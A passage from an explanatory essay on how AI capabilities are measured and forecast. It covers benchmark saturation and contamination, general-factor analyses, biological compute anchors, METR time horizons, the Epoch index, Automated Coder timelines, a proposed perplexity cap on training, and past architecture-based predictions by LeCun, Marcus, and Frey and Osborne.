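| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores for separate abilities are more useful than the totals. For example, a personal assistant has to learn an employer's habits over several years, so someone forecasting whether AI will replace one should look at long-term memory storage. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on that ability, although its total score was more than twice as high.

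Scales based on human performance also have an upper limit. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so the scheme can't record any later improvement, and a percentile stops rising once a system beats everyone in the sample. These scales can show when AI catches up with people, but a forecast that depends on AI being far better than people needs a scale that extends well beyond human performance. Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit in principle, though someone still has to write questions hard enough to test the upper levels.

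### What goes wrong with benchmarks

Better scales still need good tests, and existing tests have several well-known faults. The most visible is saturation, which happens when the best models get nearly everything right. The logistic curve is almost flat at the top, so a large difference in ability there barely changes the success rate. A model four units above a task's difficulty succeeds 98.2% of the time, and one five units above succeeds 99.3% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

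Replacing the tests helps, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has an overall index that averages ten benchmarks, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how it replaced three of them with harder ones closer to business use. The top model scored 51 after the change. Scores from before and after the change come from different sets of tests, so they don't form a single trend when plotted on one chart.

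A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then be recalling an answer when it seems to be working it out. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping questions private and having an independent third party audit the tests and results, but many of the best current benchmarks are fully public.

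Contamination makes models look stronger than they are, and weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model with good instructions, tools and supporting software. Two older models in Zhou and colleagues' study, Babbage and Davinci, often repeated the question instead of answering it, because OpenAI had not trained them to follow instructions. Some of their failures therefore had little to do with the difficulty of the questions.

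The performance of modern systems depends heavily on their supporting software. Burnell and colleagues compare adding this software to giving a person a calculator, and they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. But a system that can search the internet will pass a test of historical memory without remembering anything. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the same system can get very different results when it repeats a complex task. A low score is best treated as a lower limit on what a system can do, at least until several teams have tried hard to raise it.

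The remaining fault is poor validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks by comparing the abilities the designers had named with the abilities the questions tested. The validity score is the percentage of all the abilities listed that appear on both lists. SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. One of those nine uses civil service exam questions to test logical reasoning, but the questions also require a lot of knowledge. Another of the nine, TimeQA, is supposed to test reasoning about time, but its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show improvement.

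This standard is harsh, because a benchmark with a narrow range gets no credit even if its questions require the right ability. The ADeLe Team is also promoting its own alternative. But the problem is real, and it especially affects forecasters. If scores on a "logic" test rise because models know more facts, extending the trend will produce a forecast of knowledge mislabelled as a forecast of logic.

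### Do capabilities rise and fall together?

Measuring each capability separately is useful only if capabilities are at least partly independent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They use factor analysis and principal component analysis to find one underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in scores between models as possible.

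Most of these studies find a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that it explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, a general factor typically explains 40–60%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which used a wider range of tests, has the lowest estimate for AI, with the first component capturing about half of the variance.

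Some studies divide the scores differently. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single general factor. But it mentions work by Ruan and colleagues that describes performance with several components, and a 2023 study, also led by Burnell, that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51.

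The best way to forecast depends on how strong the general factor is. If one quantity determined every score, a forecaster could extrapolate it to predict the chance of success on any task, and would have little reason to study capabilities one by one. If the general factor were weak, each capability would need its own forecast, because progress in mathematics, for example, would be almost no help in predicting progress in customer support.

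The general factor is less decisive than the percentages make it sound. If it explains 75% of the variance, knowing a model's general score only halves the uncertainty about how it compares with other models on a typical benchmark. This is because the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, so the unexplained 25% of the variance leaves √0.25, or half, of the original spread. If the factor explains 90% of the variance, about a third of the spread remains, and if it explains 50%, about 70% remains.

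The published figures may also be too high. One reason is that a sample containing both old and new AI models will show correlations between any two abilities that have improved over time. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged three to twelve because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and also cautions that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

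People who forecast from trends can fairly rely on this shared improvement, but scores that rise together can still rise at different speeds. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of that difference may come from the tests themselves, since a point on one isn't equal to a point on the other.

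The link may also have weakened. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The later group contains just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same public benchmarks, which pushes those scores up together whether or not the underlying abilities are linked. The tests also cover a limited range of abilities. The ADeLe Team points out that Epoch AI's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

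Factor analysis also misses any capability that every model has or every model lacks, because it uses only differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of models like these would miss that capability, however much it matters for real work. For the same reason, AI could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, though the ADeLe Team thinks it inconsistent to believe both. The analysis normally subtracts the average score on each benchmark, which removes weaknesses that all models share. A strong general factor can therefore show which models are ahead without showing what even the best of them are bad at.

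The percentages also don't show why scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, the abilities share an underlying capability of the kind Dafoe described, so a developer who improves it improves all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

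After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found that the next component was high for models that did well at computer-based work but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That is a small clue in favour of the contingent view, but the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI regards the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A new benchmark of some unusual skill would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. If the contingent view is right, a trend in overall scores is a reasonable guide only to the capabilities that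 developers are paying to improve.

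## What can trends in overall AI progress predict?

Since 2020, forecasters have mostly extrapolated four measures of overall AI progress: the computation used to train a model, the length of the tasks a model can finish, a combined score from many benchmarks, and how well a model predicts text. Each has moved steadily for years at a time, but extending these trends is easier than predicting what AI will be able to do when a measure reaches a given level.

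### Computation and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much.

Cotra took the amounts of computation from biology. Suppose a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person reaches the age of about 30 after 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations. That was one of the lowest anchors. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. Cotra put most weight on anchors in between, which came from assuming a neural network about as powerful as a brain and using machine-learning data to estimate how much training it would need.

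The amount of computation a developer can afford is the money it will spend multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, and this amount grows every year. The required amount falls as algorithms improve. Each anchor gives a date when the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and the weighted dates had a median of around 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticized the method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably come from algorithms nobody had yet invented, which would change the amount of computation needed by an unknown factor. Holden Karnofsky replied that the anchors were still useful for setting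 rough bounds on the date.

Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on the importance of algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, halving in under five months. Over five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 at that rate, compared with a factor of four if it halved every two and a half years. The comparison is loose because Ho and colleagues measured benchmark performance and Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, but an error of that size would outweigh most disagreements about the brain.

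Training computation has also become a poorer sign of which models are strongest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026) adds that public estimates of training computation have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stage of training. The largest Claude models may still have used more. Inferring these models' abilities from a computation trend would also have required a good estimate of algorithmic progress, which outsiders rarely have.

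### The length of a task

A more direct approach is to measure what the systems do. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They calculated it in five steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds' work to many hours.
2. They paid skilled people to attempt the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. For tasks without enough successful attempts, they estimated a time.
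3. They ran each AI model on the tasks several times.
4. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. They plotted the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to assuming a constant doubling time.

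A model with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers determine the whole S-curve relating success rate to task length, which implies that GPT-5 would succeed on about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and that its 99% horizon was only about half a minute. The 99% figure is rough because it lies at the edge of the data, but an employer who can't tolerate errors should care more about that end of the curve than about the 50% horizon.

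The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found has since shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in a November update and found continued exponential growth in some capabilities. It gives the doubling time in the earlier version of the plot as four months.

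In early 2025, the best models had a time horizon of roughly one hour. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings, which is about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 30 months if it doubles every four.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, early 2025 | 7.4 | 52 months (mid 2029) | 30 months (around August 2027) |
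| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | 27 months (spring 2028) | 15 months (spring 2027) |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons holds for later models, the 80% horizon will reach the same length about 2.5 doublings later, which is 10 months at the fast pace and 17 at the slow one.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The individual measurements have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress at the four-month pace. The interval is this wide because there are few long tasks, and the human times for many of them are guesses. METR acknowledged the difficulty in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty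 and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that doubles every horizon moves the whole line up without changing its slope. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but the analysis could not test for this.

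Time horizons can also double at a constant rate while the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models passing through this range.

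METR's tasks also differ in kind as well as length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 blog post, points out that the short tasks include simple web searches and the long ones include machine-learning projects. A model may fail on the long tasks because it lacks specialist knowledge, not because it can't sustain work over many hours. This hardly matters for forecasting the automation of software work, since long software projects also need expertise. It matters more for applying the same horizon to a task like planning a family's holidays.

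The most serious criticism is that the benchmark trend overstates how long a task AI can complete in real work. METR's original tasks had clear success conditions that a computer could check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark trend with data OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam inferred for the same models from their benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

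Naam converted the benchmark horizons from another index instead of using METR's own measurements, and staff may give their AI tasks that nobody could complete. But even if the ratio is a few times too high, the difference is still large. Its effect on a forecast depends on whether the ratio is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the four-month pace, horizons on real work would follow the same path as the benchmark about 20 months later. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, though four months of data from one company can't settle this. If the ratio is growing, horizons on real work are also doubling more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the dates in the table above could be years too early.

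### A single score from many benchmarks

Time horizons apply to one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks, using much the same mathematics as item response theory. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

expected score of *m* on *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The slope describes how quickly a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved as models improve. Because different benchmarks have been used to test some of the same models, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. It can therefore track a long trend despite saturation, since harder benchmarks extend the scale when models outgrow easier ones.

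The trend in AI progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates this to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster than before. Reasoning models appeared around then, and laboratories began putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the scores up to early 2024 would have correctly predicted that they would keep rising, but badly underestimated how fast.

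The index may be more useful for detecting such breaks than for predicting them. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That would help if AI began to speed up its own development, since the effect should appear in the scores before the economy. The simulations had a single sharp break, though, and a gradual acceleration would be harder to recognise.

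### From a trend to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model is the most elaborate attempt to predict dates from trends. The capability it forecasts is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers. The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an Automated Coder requires, then simulates how soon the industry will reach that amount, accounting for how much AI itself speeds up research. Repeating this with many different assumptions produces a probability distribution over arrival dates, which each forecaster then adjusts by judgement.

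The original version used time horizons to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree over whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, compared with ten if every doubling takes four months.

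They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Their simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. These inputs are uncertain. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, whereas a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4.

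| Median date for the Automated Coder | Early 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |

Only part of these shifts came from new data. In April, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, but he also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. At four months per doubling, lowering the required horizon brings the forecast date forward by about six months on its own. That change was a judgement about what the capability requires, which can't be read from a trend line. Lifland's August forecast also covered an extremely wide range of dates, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070.

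In November the forecasters revised their views again, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The revised forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which covers only one company and is so uncertain that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

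### Smooth averages, sudden skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, warned that a language model's specific capabilities can be hard to forecast even though its loss falls predictably. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. It falls very regularly as developers increase computation, data and model size. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work that established these "scaling laws", in which ten times the computation cut the loss by roughly 11%.

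Particular skills improved less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right. Forecasters could not have used the loss curve to predict the size at which arithmetic would start to work.

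Both can be true because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 as it learns to add. The average loss falls by 5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00005, far too little to notice.

Later work made loss look more informative for a while. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and also predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes did about equally well on benchmarks if their losses were equal. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved. A forecaster who knows that level for a given skill can use the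 trend in loss to predict when models will gain the skill. But researchers found these levels by looking at models that had already passed them.

Reinforcement learning then weakened the link between loss and capability. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

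### The perplexity dispute of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to limit AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so prediction quality is the thing to track. Perplexity is another way to express loss. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 is a perplexity of e^0.7 ≈ 2, which means the model is on average about as unsure of the next token as it would be of a coin toss.

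Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Ganguli and colleagues found the same difficulty four years earlier, and Pachocki still faces it with perhaps the best data in the world. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart of past models that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

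Even the timing is hard to extrapolate. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window of 0.02 would take 11 months at the old rate and under seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration may not be quite as sharp as it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports concerns that the sample of code was small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens distorted the early points, though it doubts that the shape is an artefact.

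Different measures of AI progress can show very different rates. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while growth in the Epoch index sped up by 90% over much the same period. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have concluded that AI had almost stopped improving during some of the fastest progress on record.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan writes that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. In Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own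 safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on how much progress a limit on loss would miss. It covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate also comes from a period without a cap, when developers had less reason to get as much as they could from reinforcement learning than they would under one.

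Companies are also hard to compare because, as Manheim notes, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 175. The one that divides the page into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that divides it into 350 has a loss of 0.50 and seems to have passed OpenAI's window long ago. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

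Both sides have a point, but Kaplan's matters more for forecasting. Loss is probably the best available guide to what pretraining alone will produce. The capabilities people use come from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the balance has shifted twice in three years.

### Which tasks, and for whom

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming. In METR's November tests, models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, when they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. A ten-point rise in the index could therefore come mainly from better coding, which would change the work of programmers, or mainly from better judgement, which would affect managers, editors and civil servants.

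High scores don't show that a system can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Trends are somewhat more useful for predicting how widely a capability could spread among developers. If the sixfold annual gain in efficiency continues, then in two years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today using about 3 × 10²⁴, which many more organisations can afford. A government could therefore expect more developers to have a given overall level of AI, but it couldn't predict from the trend whether they will use it to design drugs, replace call-centre staff or hack hospitals.

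## Can a system's architecture show what it will be able to do?

Trends in overall scores don't show which tasks AI will learn, and many people have tried to predict this from how the systems work. They usually argue that systems built in a certain way can't do a certain task, and that future systems will be built in the same way. The first premise is technical, and mathematicians can sometimes prove it. The second is itself a forecast, and people often leave it unstated. In a more hopeful version of the argument, people infer what systems will learn next from how developers train them.

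### Written rules and cheap predictions

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the study that put 47% of jobs at risk from automation, starts from the premise that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer writing rules for every contingency, but adds that learning from data had already removed the need for written rules. Frey and Osborne thought that, given enough data, engineers could automate almost anything except work involving complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence. They did not expect that work to be automated for another decade or two. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, is a little unfair to treat the starting premise as the study's forecast and say that deep learning proved it wrong.

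But their reasons for two of the exceptions still relied on the old premise. They wrote that the main obstacle to creative machines was stating our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. For conversation, they thought someone would have to supply common sense that people find difficult to articulate. Language models later learned a good deal of both from text and from people's ratings of their answers, without anyone having to spell out the values or the common sense.

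A decade after their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They recalled rating software engineers, journalists and scientists as low-risk. Yet the 2013 paper had predicted algorithms that would learn to write programs from large databases of code. Their exception for manual work has been more accurate. They based it on how badly robots handled irregular objects and recovered from mistakes, and robots still struggle with both.

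The reappraisal also forecast that the upper limit for language models "may not be too far from current models", meaning GPT-4. Frey and Osborne doubted that developers could find much more text or would pay for much more computation. Models in 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, partly because developers found a different way to train them. Frey made the forecast conditional in the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, where he expects the 2013 bottlenecks to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs". That leaves open whether there will be a breakthrough, which is most of what a reader wants to know.

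The economists Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) made a subtler mistake. In the mid-2010s the leading method was supervised learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, they called machine intelligence "in its essence, a prediction technology". They argued that cheaper prediction would make human judgment more valuable. In medicine, for example, a machine would predict the result of each treatment and a person would weigh the results for a particular patient. In *Cheap Prediction*, an extract from their later book, they wrote that "Prediction does not get us HAL", the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

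Prediction is still an accurate description of how these systems work. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) defend the label in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*. But almost any skill can be recast as predicting what a skilled person would do, even judgment, as the 2016 article partly conceded, so the label ruled out very little. The economists were wrong about which tasks would prove suited to prediction. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb says he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Driving, one of the book's main examples, took much longer than the economists expected, and there are still plenty of radiologists.

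### What language models were never going to do

The best-known argument against language models is a formula. Under the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", a lecture slide by LeCun (2024) considers models that write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then

P(correct answer of n tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ

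If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. According to the slide, this can't be fixed without "a major redesign".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. It appears on a version of the slide described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in an interview.

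The result is very different if the model can recover from errors. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance (e) of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 1% chance (r) at each token of noticing and getting back on track. In the long run it is on track r / (r + e) = 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%, of the time, however long the answer is.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described reasoning models correcting themselves when they noticed an unproductive line of thought. Sceptics had thought this was out of reach because, as the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* sets out their case, a model could learn to correct itself only from a collection of models' mistakes and the right continuations many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning supplied something similar, because models make their own mistakes on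 practice problems and training rewards them for fixing an error on the way to a right answer.

LeCun had made a narrower claim in October 2023, that bigger models and more data would not fix the limited reasoning and planning of autoregressive models (LeCun 2023). Read literally, this may have been right, since much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models write out long chains of reasoning. But the improved models still write one token at a time, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that the design was the obstacle. This mistake was common. In December 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said that pretty much everybody agreed current language models were not a path to superintelligence, and that planning was the visibly missing piece (quoted in Willison 2023).

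Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, made a claim that was easier to test. In early 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that autoregressive language models cannot, by themselves, plan or check their own plans. Their tests included Blocksworld, in which the solver must find the moves that restack some blocks, and a disguised version with the same logic but meaningless names. That September, the group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier language model had reached 5%. It solved about 24% of the puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

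Kambhampati replied that o1 was a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so the claim about language models still stood. That reply is hard to accept as a defence of an argument from architecture, because DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, is an autoregressive transformer that became a reasoning model through further training. Kambhampati's proposal to pair language models with outside programs that check their plans has held up much better. Mathematicians now do much the same when they check AI-written proofs with the proof checker Lean.

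LeCun's slide also cited work on compositional tasks, which chain many small steps together. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. A year later Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out its working. They trained it first on examples that included the working, then gradually removed it. The model's design predated GPT-4, so the earlier failures had come from the training.

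The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", because neural networks without explicit symbols generalise poorly beyond their training examples. That May he listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI is close to doing this, if it can't already. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. Another was reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The same report mentions AI moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is impressive, but the task is easier to specify than Marcus's, because the old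 program shows what the new one should do. His prediction that AI won't be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks safe.

Marcus replied in 2025 that the newer systems succeed because they use symbolic tools such as code interpreters, as he had long recommended. This reply has some merit, but it supports his advice on how to build AI better than it supports his forecast that deep learning would hit a wall.

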